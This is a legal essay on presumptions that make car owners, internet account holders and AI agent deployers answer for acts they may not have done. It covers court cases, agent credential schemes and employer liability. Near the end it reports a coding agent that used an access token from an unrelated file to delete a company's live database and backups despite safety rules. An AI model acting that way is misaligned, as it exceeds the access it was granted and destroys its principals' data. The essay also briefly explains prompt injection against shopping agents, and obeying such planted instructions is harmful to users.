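Joost Falk's case tested the Dutch rule for car owners. The authorities fined him 240 guilders (about €109) after someone driving his car failed to give way at a pedestrian crossing. Falk named the driver. He also explained that he was bankrupt and had fallen out with the man, so he had no realistic hope of recovering the money. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint. It agreed with the Dutch Supreme Court that traffic offences are very common and drivers hard to stop, that most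 private cars on the road are driven by their owners, and that the fine is limited. It also agreed that the owner can challenge the fine in court and reclaim it from the driver. Falk's case shows that these options can be of little use, since he could neither avoid the fine nor, in practice, recover it.

The British duty to name the driver raised a different objection, that it forces people to incriminate themselves. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the Grand Chamber held by fifteen votes to two that there was no violation. The judges reasoned that people who keep cars accept some duties, and that section 172 requires them only to say who was driving. The penalty was moderate, with a maximum fine of £1,000, and a keeper who could not have found out who was driving had a defence. The judges contrasted this with an Irish law that made suspects give a full account of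 their movements or go to prison.

Austria lost *Krumpholz v. Austria* (2010) at the European Court of Human Rights on facts that look much like Falk's. Radar recorded Claus Krumpholz's car at 181 km/h where the limit was 130. He replied that he had not been driving or even in Austria, that several people used the car, and that he kept no records. The authorities dropped a charge of failing to name the driver and convicted him of speeding instead, reasoning that an owner who wouldn't explain must have been driving. The Court found a violation because Austria had no statute that presumed the keeper was the driver or made the keeper liable for the offence, the speed reading was no evidence of who was driving, and nobody had held a hearing to question Krumpholz and judge whether he was telling the truth.

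The Netherlands could make an owner pay on evidence too weak to convict an Austrian owner of speeding. The Dutch statute and its safeguards made the difference. Courts therefore have a poor basis for creating a penal presumption about agents from an account holder's silence. If a state wants such a presumption, its legislature should enact it and specify what the account holder can prove to rebut it.

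### Three limits

The clearest limit on the presumptions in these cases is that the penalties are small, although there is no fixed ceiling. Missouri's court thought $100 and two licence points were too much for a presumption that shifted the burden of persuasion. The Strasbourg court accepted a far larger fine for Salabiaku, who had ignored a warning. Under the European test, courts weigh the penalty against the purpose and the available defences, so a heavier penalty requires a better chance to rebut the presumption.

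Owners must have a real chance to rebut the presumption, but judges have sometimes accepted one that was hard to use. Thieves took Steven Romet's driving licence in 1995, and the Dutch vehicle agency then registered 1,737 vehicles in his name. He received tax bills and fines, was detained for not paying, and lost his welfare benefits because he appeared to own so many vehicles. In *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint about the presumption of innocence because he could have contested each fine by arguing that someone else was responsible. But it found that the state had violated his right to private life, because the authorities should have cancelled the licence as proof of identity once he reported the theft, and they took more than 16 months. The court awarded him €9,000.

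The link between the two facts also has to be rational, and it can weaken over time. According to an opinion in *Unverferth v. City of Florissant*, another Missouri camera case, presuming that the owner had parked the car might have been reasonable in 1949, when the head of a household often held the title and did most of the driving, but that reasoning no longer worked for red-light cameras. A rule like Chicago's depends less on this link because it rests on the owner's control over who borrows the car. It still depends on the owner having some control, and Romet had none over any of those 1,737 vehicles.

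These limits come mainly from cases about fines and convictions. The American civil cases show that a legislature has more freedom to choose a presumption for a civil suit, such as one by D against Ana for the price of 36 chairs.

### When no one is driving

The owner of a driverless taxi is unlikely to claim that someone else was driving. Rules that fine a vehicle's owner apply to the taxi unchanged, since it has a number plate and a registered owner. In 2024, San Francisco issued 589 parking tickets to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there.

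Rules that punish the driver fit self-driving cars badly. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. Some legislatures had already chosen someone to hold responsible in place of the driver. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purpose of traffic law. Georgia's definition of an operator includes a person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised system drives, and makes a company answerable to the regulator for that system.

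Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has allowed a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead of a ticket. The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the permits that let the cars operate. The state can use a series of notices to spot a fault in the software, and losing its permit would harm a company much more than a traffic fine it could easily pay.

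Camera citations in Austin, Texas, show why this might work better. The city's school district has cameras on its buses that record vehicles passing while children get on or off. By late November 2025, the district had recorded 19 such violations by Waymo taxis since the start of the school year. A human driver who gets a ticket may stop next time, but Waymo's taxis all run the same software, so the 19 citations pointed to one problem. Waymo recalled the software in December to fix it, but the district reported more violations afterwards.

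Waymo is a simple case because it develops the driving system, owns the taxis and runs the service. Lawmakers did not have to choose between firms B and C in any of these laws, let alone between B and Ana. If a private owner buys a self-driving car and subscribes to its software, "owner of the system" and "person who causes the vehicle to move" could mean different people. With most software agents, these roles are already split between different parties.

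### Who was using the connection?

Internet connections resemble AI agents more than cars do, because the evidence is a digital record and several people may share an account. Film and music companies trace illegal file sharing to an IP address, the number that identifies a connection. The internet provider can match that address to the customer who pays the bill, but other people in the household may use the same connection.

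German courts presume that the holder of the connection did the sharing, but only if nobody else could have used it at the time. The holder must make reasonable inquiries, say whether others had access, and name those who could have done the sharing on their own. If he does, the copyright owner must prove who was responsible. German lawyers call the holder's duty a secondary burden of presentation. It resembles a burden of production, though the holder need only give a specific and plausible account and doesn't have to prove who did the sharing.

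The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied this in its *BearShare* judgment of January 2014. Record companies wanted a police officer to pay €3,454.60 in legal costs for a warning letter about 3,749 music files. His 20-year-old stepson had admitted to the police that he had shared them. The court held that the officer was not liable because he had no duty to warn an adult relative about file sharing without a specific reason to suspect him.

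The harder question is how far the owner of a connection must investigate their own family. The *Afterlife* case of 2016 concerned a *Resident Evil* film shared over a husband's internet connection, which his wife also used from her own computer. Both denied sharing the film. The court ruled that the husband did not have to monitor his wife's internet use or search her computer for file-sharing software, because the law protects marriage and family life. The film company's claim failed because it couldn't prove which of them had shared the film.

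A holder who knows who used the connection but won't say is more likely to be held liable. In 2017 the same court held two parents liable because they knew which of their children had shared a Rihanna album and refused to name the child. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice added that national law can't let a holder escape liability merely by pointing out that a relative had access, without details of when or how the relative used the connection. German law therefore encourages holders to give names, but unlike section 172, it doesn't make silence a separate offence.

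American federal courts in the western states require more from the claimant at the start. Thomas Gonzales ran an adult care home in Oregon, where residents and visitors could use his internet connection. A company that owned the film *The Cobbler* traced a download to that connection and sued him. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that to state a claim, the company had to allege something more than his being the registered subscriber to connect him to the download. The company ended up owing him about $17,000 in legal fees.

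The formula from the thousand disputed actions helps explain both approaches. Suppose four people share a connection and each is equally likely to be responsible. The holder is then responsible in 25% of cases. On the earlier figures, a presumption reduced mistakes only if the presumed person was responsible in more than 30% of cases, even when 70% of innocent people could clear themselves, so presuming the holder responsible would add mistakes here. German courts avoid most of this problem by dropping the presumption once the holder gives a credible account of who else had access. The Ninth Circuit avoids it by making no presumption, but more copyright owners then recover nothing.

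### Where agents differ

A car must display a number plate, and a public authority keeps a register of who owns it. With an AI agent, D may see only a name that the operator typed in, or an IP address that belongs to a large cloud provider and is shared by thousands of unrelated agents. Agent credentials could partly serve the same purpose as a number plate. Until they are common and hard to fake, D's position is closer to that of the film company in *Cobbler Nevada* than to that of the city of Chicago.

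Even if an AI agent had a perfect license plate, the plate would have to be registered to somebody. A car register names one owner, who can usually be presumed to decide who drives. B's account records name Ana as the customer, but the server and the agent's settings belong to B. A rule that the "owner" pays would need to specify whether the owner is Ana or B.

A car can also be in only one place at a time. An owner whose car was in a garage in Lyon has a good defence against a ticket from Lille. One account can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, so proof that Ana's agent was booking a hotel at 3 p.m. doesn't show that it wasn't also ordering chairs. Those copies can also commit many violations quickly. At Chicago's rate of $90, a thousand unlawful orders would cost the account holder $90,000, which a court might no longer regard as a small penalty. Romet got into similar trouble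 through a single stolen licence, but the agency took more than a year to register all those vehicles. Someone who stole Ana's login could do as much damage overnight.

The size of the harm is a bigger difficulty. The Dutch rule covers only offences that cause no injury or damage, and the judges who approved it relied on the fine being limited. A court can't use a precedent about a €109 fine to justify making Alice pay for the whole break-in at the cloud provider whenever she can't prove she wasn't involved. Alice would also find it harder to recover the money, because a car owner usually knows who borrowed the car, while an account holder may have to find a stranger in another country.

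The Dutch authorities also encountered people who were paid to have cars registered in their names. In *Romet*, the government called them "straw men" and said it could almost never collect from them because they hid or had no assets. A register of AI agents would attract the same practice, since paying someone to lend a name would be cheaper than answering for what the agent did.

Camera law is a better model for minor penalties, such as a small fine when an agent ignores a website's limit on automated requests. Even for these, a legislature would need evidence that account holders are usually responsible, as the Dutch court could assume owners of private cars were. It would also need to cap the total fine when one fault produces hundreds of violations, and to let people cancel stolen credentials immediately.

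The duty to name the driver would be easier to apply to AI agents than any rule about who pays. An authority could send firm B the time and number of an order and give it 28 days to identify the customer. B would know who the customer was more often than a parent knows which child took the car, and the rule for companies in section 172 would stop B from using missing records as an excuse if it had unreasonably failed to keep them. The question would have to stay as narrow as the one in *O'Halloran*, since B's logs may also contain Ana's messages, addresses and card details. In Britain the power belongs to the police, and a law that let any shop demand a customer's name would be open to abuse.

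If B repeatedly couldn't say who was behind its sessions, the authorities could follow Germany's example and order it to keep records from then on. The order wouldn't help a shop that had already lost money, and an anonymous operator abroad would ignore it.

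## Identifying an agent and the person behind it

Before a court can presume anything about the order for 40 chairs, D has to show which agent placed it, who is behind that agent, what that person allowed it to do, and that nobody forged the record. A scheme can prove one of these very well and be useless for proving the others.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin identity" to mean the link between an AI system's action and a human principal, and compares it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. "Thick identity" means telling AI agents apart as actors with stable goals, which matters if the law is to sanction the agents themselves. A presumption about Ana, B or C needs only thin identity.

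Even identifying the agent can be hard. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. It starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents, and together they connect his house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and the one that approved the change gave a name and build number that nobody recognises.

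### An ID for each session

In an early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggested giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID would hold a unique number along with information such as the deployer's name, past incidents, and links to any agents the session started. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that plane's maintenance history.

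With such an ID, D's records would contain a session number, which B's database would connect to Ana's account. The links between agents could help with larger cases, such as a scenario from Chan and colleagues in which a fraudster's agent starts several others that each make scam calls. Police take the ID from one call and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that police could instead trace the agents' IP addresses through internet providers, so the IDs might only save time.

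An attacker could alter an ID on its way to D, invent one and claim that B issued it, or attach B's genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures help against all three, but they don't guarantee that an ID's contents are accurate. B could sign an ID that links to an outdated description of its system, and the signature would still be valid.

Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would include the user's identity only in high-stakes settings.

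### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a scheme for signing the requests that programs send to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Meunier and Major, engineers at Cloudflare and Google, are writing the protocol for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The document became an official working-group draft on 1 September 2026 (IETF, 2026), so it is not yet a finished standard.

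If B used it for the chair order, the steps would be:

1. B creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures. Anyone who has the public key can check them.
2. B publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
3. When the agent is ready to order, B's software writes a short text containing D's web address, the address of B's directory, a start and expiry time, and a fingerprint of the key. It signs this text with the private key.
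4. The agent sends D the order together with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of B's directory.
5. D's server fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, or uses a recent copy, and finds the key with the matching fingerprint.
6. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature against the key.

Someone who only types "B's shopping agent" into a request fails at the last step because he doesn't have B's private key. If the check succeeds, D knows that whoever signed the text held the private key matching a public key on B's website. Meunier and Major warn that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether anyone authorised the request. The signature doesn't identify Ana. They advise against giving individual people their own keys, because websites could use them for tracking.

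A companion IETF draft from May 2026 would let an operator publish a card stating its identity and purpose. The operator writes the card, so D would still need some reason to believe it.

The signature may not cover the number of chairs either. The signed text must name D's website, but it can omit the page and the contents of the order. Someone who copied a signed request for 4 chairs could therefore reuse the signature on an order for 40 until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Encryption makes copying difficult for an outsider, but less so for a company that handles D's web traffic. B can prevent reuse on a different order by also signing a digest of the order, a short code that changes if the contents change. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

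Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague worried these signatures might not be secure enough for the purpose. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. In practice, D should ask for the digest, because without it a signature is poor evidence of what B's agent ordered.

### Proof that Ana gave the task

To connect the order to Ana, D needs a record that she created. Many websites already let people log in through a Google or Facebook account, or let one app read data held by another. The protocols for this, OpenID Connect and OAuth, use tokens, which are digital permission slips. They were designed for people and ordinary apps. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when developers use OAuth for agents without changing it, the agent either reuses the user's own token, so the website can't tell the agent from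 the user, or gets a long-lasting key that hardly limits what it can do.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed using three tokens instead. The first identifies Ana and the second describes the agent. Ana signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and when the permission ends. D could check all three with the company that handles Ana's login.

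Suppose Ana's delegation token allowed the agent to spend $300 on kitchen chairs, but the agent ordered $2,000 worth. D's system could have refused the order. If D shipped the chairs anyway, the token would be Ana's best evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority and that D could have known. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by what a reasonable outsider would think she had authorised. South and colleagues expect checkable delegation to reduce reliance on appearances. It should also weaken the position of a shop that ignores a limit it could read.

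The difficult part is recording what Ana allowed. Software can enforce a spending limit or a list of permitted shops, but "4 chairs for my kitchen" must first be turned into such a rule. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the rule for the user to approve. They acknowledge that the model may get it wrong and that people who see too many requests approve them without reading. If Ana approved a rule that allowed 40 chairs, the token would be strong evidence that she had permitted 40, even though she meant to permit only 4.

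American contract law can already give such a procedure some effect. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. So if Ana and D had agreed that D would check spending limits, and D didn't, D could lose the sale.

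Payment companies have applied the same idea to individual purchases. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a "cart mandate" listing the goods and price. A buyer who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. A cart mandate for 40 chairs would be much better evidence against Ana than B's session log, because it contains the number in dispute. An intent mandate would be weaker evidence, since 40 cheap chairs might fit within a high price limit. Visa and Mastercard launched their own programmes in 2025. Visa's lets a shop check a signature from an agent that Visa has approved, and Mastercard's issues payment tokens tied to a particular agent.

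The number of agents that can spend money is likely to grow. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted 46 published tool servers that could make payments for agents in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

All these records become less useful when agents pass tasks to other agents. B's agent might pass the search for chairs to a second company's agent, which passes the checkout to a third. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every service in such a chain trace the permission back to Ana. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) had proposed a format for recording the chain, but D can't use it until B and the other companies adopt it. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments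 on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. That August, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, still listed agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies needed to fill.

### How many agents identify themselves

Few widely used agents made themselves easy to identify at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 of them:

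| What the agent or its developer did | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Published a stable name and IP addresses that websites could check | 7 |
| Used a browser name like Chrome's and a home or local connection | 6 |
| Signed its requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Had no documented practice of disclosing by default that it was an AI | 21 |

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. The figures also predate the IETF's adoption of the Web Bot Auth draft, so more agents may sign their requests now.

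Some developers have chosen not to identify their agents. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant". The comparison is partly fair, since a personal shopper doesn't have to tell the shop who sent her. But unlike Comet, a human agent who makes a contract without revealing that she acts for someone else is ordinarily bound by it herself, so the shop can sue her.

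Impostors also copy the names of well-known agents. DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's agent and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's. Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of the requests that used its name.

An unsigned name may be weak evidence in a dispute, even though more than 97% of requests using the name were genuine, because disputes are not a random sample of requests. If a fake request is 50 times as likely as a genuine one to end in a dispute, only about 45% of disputed requests would be genuine. That is below the roughly 53% that a presumption needed in the earlier calculation when few innocent operators could clear themselves. The multiplier of 50 is invented, but thieves and scammers have far more reason than B to hide behind somebody else's name.

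### Anonymity and split knowledge

A law that made every agent carry a credential would remove some of this uncertainty. The main objection is that it would also expose users and end anonymous speech. People use agents to publish, and some of them, such as employees reporting fraud at work, have good reasons to hide their names. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a leaflet written by an agent could raise the same issue.

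Chan and colleagues recognised privacy risks in their proposal. The times and details in an incident report could reveal who a user was. Companies could follow an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, and thieves or governments could get hold of the database that links IDs to accounts. The delegation tokens have a similar weakness, because the company that handles Ana's login could see which services her agent visits.

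One response is to divide the information. A session ID already does this to some extent, because D has the number and B has the name. But B knows both what the agent did and whom it did it for. China has built a national system that aims to keep the name from every business involved. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it from the inside, since they work for organisations that built or run it. It works as follows:

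1. A person proves her identity, including with a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police.
2. The ministry gives a second public body, the State Information Center (SIC), a reference number for that person but not her name.
3. SIC links the number to her agent's public key. It issues a credential showing that the agent belongs to a verified person.
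4. When a service asks, the agent proves that it has such a credential, and the service keeps the proof.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order SIC to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to match it to a name.

Under what He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding", SIC never receives the name, and the ministry never learns which agent is involved. They wrote before the system's public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and said no law then required anyone to use it.

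The system offers good protection against businesses and thieves. If Ana's agent used it, D would know that a verified person was behind the order but would have no identity record to sell or lose, though it would still have her delivery address. A thief who copied one agency's database would get either names or agents, but couldn't match them. But the agent keeps the same public identifier everywhere, so companies could combine their records of it, and an agent that books one family's appointments will soon reveal whose it is.

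Someone who uses an agent to criticise the government is well protected from advertisers but poorly protected from the government itself. Both agencies belong to the same government, and He and colleagues say that a state able to compel both can identify anyone in the system. The barriers are legal and procedural, and no technical control would stop an improper request. The agencies don't tell a person when she has been traced. Each keeps its own log, but no oversight body can currently combine the two to look for abuse. Government agencies can also ask SIC to cut off all of a person's agents, and He and colleagues have not settled what right of appeal she would have.

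Cryptography could strengthen the split by requiring several key holders to cooperate before anyone could recover a name. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but expect the state to appoint the key holders in practice. A country could reduce that problem by giving one key to a court and another to an independent ombudsman.

The split also disadvantages people whom agents harm. D could not find out who Ana was without persuading the authorities to trace her. He et al. justify tracing partly by the need to deal with breaches of contract, but they also warn against powers that start with serious crime and spread to civil disputes. D's claim for the price of 36 chairs is a civil dispute. If the authorities refuse to trace Ana, D cannot use a presumption against her, because D has no name to put on the claim. If they agree, they are using a national identity system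 to settle a civil dispute.

Splitting the knowledge addresses concerns about exposure to businesses, but not about anonymous speech. Limiting where the law requires identification would better protect such speech. A legislature could require credentials for purchases and payments, where the seller often learns the buyer's name anyway, but not for publishing. Victims of anonymous defamation by an agent would then have as much trouble finding the author as they do when a human posts it.

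### Stolen keys, shared accounts and no credential at all

Under Web Bot Auth, websites may keep accepting a stolen key after its owner has withdrawn it. If a thief copies B's private key, B can remove the matching public key from its directory, but Meunier and Major provide no way to warn websites that have already saved it. Suppose D's server fetches the directory at 8 a.m. and keeps its copy for a day. If B discovers the theft and removes the key at 9 a.m., the thief's requests can still pass D's check until 8 the next morning. In the Chinese system, services check a fresh proof for each call, so a cancelled credential stops working at the next call. This also gives the authorities an effective way to cut someone off.

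When an account is shared, records can identify the wrong user even if nobody has stolen anything. If the agent logs in to D's shop with Ana's own token, D's records will show Ana, not the agent, as the user. If her husband and son also use her account with B, the record will identify Ana even when one of them asked for the chairs. Shared internet connections cause the same problem, and a credential solves it only if each person has their own.

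Businesses have a larger version of the problem. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. An agent that a company's managers have never heard of could be using the company's login or key. The company may still be the right party to hold responsible, because it controls access to its accounts, but the credential would not show who instructed the agent.

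Copies of an agent can share a key too. In the Chinese system, an agent and the helpers it starts may all sign with the same key, so the record can't show which of them acted. That matters little if they all belong to one person. Straw men are a more serious problem, because someone who has passed the identity check once can link any number of agents to their identity. He and colleagues assume that a black market in verified identities will appear, as it has with other real-name systems.

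An agent with a valid credential can also be following a stranger's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and the agent treats them as part of its task. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses to such attacks in two of the five browser agents they examined. If a malicious page had told B's agent to order 40 chairs, B's signature and Ana's delegation token would both still be genuine.

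Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run an agent with no credential. Chan and colleagues left such agents to future work, but suggested a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of security certificates for websites. Such a service would help Ana get an ID if she ran her own shopping agent and D required one, but a burglar could still run an agent without an ID.

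### What a credential should prove in court

A valid credential can justify a presumption, but only about the fact that it supports. These are reasonable starting points:

| What D has | What a court could presume | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A name typed into the request | Nothing | Who sent it |
| A signature from a key on B's website | B's service contacted D | What it ordered, and for whom |
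| A signature that also covers the order | B's service placed this order | Who gave the task |
| A delegation token signed with Ana's key | Ana authorised the agent within the stated limits | Whether the order was within them |
| A purchase mandate for 40 chairs signed with Ana's key | Ana approved this order | Whether she has a defence, such as mistake |

Only the last two rows support a presumption against Ana, and how well they support it depends on who controls her key. If B's app creates the key, stores it and signs whenever Ana taps "OK", her signature is another of B's records, and B has an interest in showing that the mistake was hers. Before putting the burden of persuasion on Ana, a court should want evidence that she alone could use the key or that she saw the number 40 when she approved it.

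B is better placed to rebut a presumption based on its own signature, because it chose how to store the key and can check its logs for the session. But Chan and colleagues argue that investigators should not treat an ID as the only or conclusive evidence, because innocent people may lack the skill or money to expose a flaw in the system. That supports a rebuttable presumption over a conclusive one. It also suggests a lighter burden for someone who runs an agent at home than for a company with a security team. Either may be able to rebut the presumption by proving that a thief had the key.

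A missing credential should not create a presumption against anyone. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests are unsigned, so site operators can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether it is a person or a program. Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. D could do this by accepting small unsigned orders as usual and asking for payment in advance on large ones. If D ships 40 chairs on credit to an unidentified guest, it has accepted some of the risk.

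The lack of a credential can matter once other evidence has identified the operator. Suppose a law required agents to sign purchases, and bank records showed that B had placed an unsigned order. A court could then hold the missing signature against B, much as British law can hold missing driver records against a company. Deliberate disguise is worse, because an operator who makes its agent look like a person using Chrome has taken a step to avoid identification. A court could reasonably count that against the operator.

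Without some consequence of this kind, a presumption based on signatures would mostly catch the operators who are willing to sign. B would become easier to sue each time its agent identified itself, while a competitor whose agent passed for a human shopper would not. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks and similar services to ask for IDs when agents make large transactions. An operator who wanted its agent to spend large sums would then have to sign, even if signing hurt its chances in court.

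## Presuming the deployer: the employer's liability as a model

A signature from B's key can show that B's service placed the order for 40 chairs, but not who should answer for the mistake. A court could treat the agent as an employee of B, the deployer. Employers have long had to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and some states already presume that the driver of a company's car was working for the company.

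### When employers pay for their employees

Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The employer pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. In the United States, the usual summary of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under section 7.07, a claimant has to prove that:

1. the wrongdoer was an employee, meaning someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work;
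2. the employee committed a tort, which is a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud;
3. the employee was acting within the scope of employment, either by doing assigned work or by doing something else that the employer had a right to control.

An act is outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If D's driver hits a parked car while delivering Ana's chairs, D pays, even if it trained him well. D ordinarily doesn't have to pay if the driver finishes his round, takes the van to the beach without asking and hits a car there.

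Under Section 7.03, an employer can also be liable for its own conduct, such as carelessly choosing or supervising the person who caused the harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply both ideas to AI. A business that picks an unsuitable agent could be liable for negligent selection, and one that fails to watch it could be liable for negligent supervision. If the agent then recruits other agents for parts of the task, Gabison and Xian would treat a bad choice as a failure of supervision. Both claims require proof of carelessness, which may be missing in Alice's case.

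The main exception to vicarious liability covers independent contractors. If D hires a haulage firm and specifies only the address and the date, the haulage firm pays for the accident. D can still be liable in some cases, for example when the work is unusually dangerous. The contractor rule is tolerable for victims because they can sue the haulage firm. A software agent cannot be sued, so letting B treat its agent as a "contractor" would leave the victim with nobody to sue unless the law made the developer pay instead.

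Contracts depend more on apparent authority, the doctrine that could bind Ana to what D reasonably thought she had authorised. Section 2.03 also requires D to trace its belief to something the principal said or did, so the agent's own assurance isn't enough. Suppose B tells shops that its agents may spend up to $5,000 in B's name, but privately limits them to $1,000. D can hold B to an agent's $2,000 order. Apparent authority can also make a principal liable for certain torts, such as an agent's false statement to a customer, even if the agent isn't an employee.

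### Can software commit a tort?

Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and a shopping agent can't commit one because it owes nobody a legal duty. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unexpected ways. A court that followed this view strictly would ask only whether B had been careless.

A legislature could instead ask whether the conduct would have been a tort if a human employee had done it, as Rhode Island's bill does for developers. A human assistant who broke into the cloud provider's servers would plainly have committed a tort. The test is harder to apply to mistakes that people rarely make. Perhaps no human assistant would have misread 4 as 40, but a court might not want to call every such error negligent.

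Wrongs that require intent are even harder. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a US Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies only if a person accesses a computer intentionally. Neither Alice nor the company behind her assistant intended to access those servers.

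Dogs may be a better comparison on this point, since nobody asks whether a dog was negligent. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that draws on medieval English animal law. They compare a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian. Their example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The organisation behind such a system would have to fix its mistakes and compensate anyone it harmed. Riskier systems under human control would be "pit bulls", which would face closer regulation but still have an owner who answers for them.

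The dog comparison avoids the problem of fault, but employment law is more useful for deciding which acts belong to the owner's business, because a dog has no assigned task to depart from.

### Presumptions after a car accident

After a collision, the injured person may know who owned the other car but not why the driver was using it. Section 20-71.1 of North Carolina's General Statutes helps by treating the car's registration in a company's name as prima facie evidence that the company owned it, that the company was legally responsible for the driver's conduct, and that he was driving for the company's benefit and in the course of his employment. Prima facie evidence is sufficient unless someone rebuts it.

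The claimant must still prove that the driver was negligent, and the company can offer evidence that he was on an errand of his own. Under the North Carolina Supreme Court's decision in *DeArmon v. B. Mears Corp.* (1985), a claimant whose only evidence that the driver was on company business is the registration can still reach the jury, but the judge must tell the jurors to find for the owner on that issue if they believe the owner's evidence. The presumption therefore has more effect than one that disappears once the owner offers contrary evidence, though the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant.

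New York makes car owners liable for more, although its courts presume only that the driver had permission. Under section 388 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law, an owner is liable for the negligence of anyone who drives the car with permission, whether or not on the owner's business. The owner needs substantial evidence to rebut the presumption. In 2006, in a dispute between an insurer and Amtrak, the state's highest court held that the case doesn't automatically end when both owner and driver deny that there was permission. This precedent is useful for agents because B and its customer may both find it convenient to deny having authorised an action.

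A version of North Carolina's rule for AI agents could make a valid signature from B's key prima facie evidence that B deployed the agent and that the agent was acting within a task B had set it up to do. If the agent damaged D's website, D could get to trial without first reconstructing B's settings. B could then use its logs to rebut the evidence.

B might compare itself to a car rental company. Under the Graves Amendment, which Congress passed in 2005, a vehicle rental company is not liable for a customer's driving merely because it owns the car, provided that it was not itself negligent. This analogy fits B poorly because B's instructions and limits affect what the agent does throughout the task, whereas a rental company doesn't control how its customer drives. The comparison works well for a business that only rents B a server.

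### The argument for the deployer

The first reason to presume the deployer responsible is that B chose the agent. B could have picked a more cautious model, or tested the one it chose on a few hundred orders before launch. D had no say, and Ana probably didn't know which model she was using. But B may have had little information on which to base its choice. Gabison and Xian point out that models can respond differently to the same request, or to a paraphrase of it, so good test results don't rule out a bad order later.

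B also decided what the agent could access. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent could still access a token that allowed it to delete live data.

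The incident supports holding deployers responsible, since PocketOS could have kept the token elsewhere. It also shows how easily a deployer can grant a permission without meaning to. The cloud platform might have prevented the loss by requiring a second confirmation, so it had some control too.

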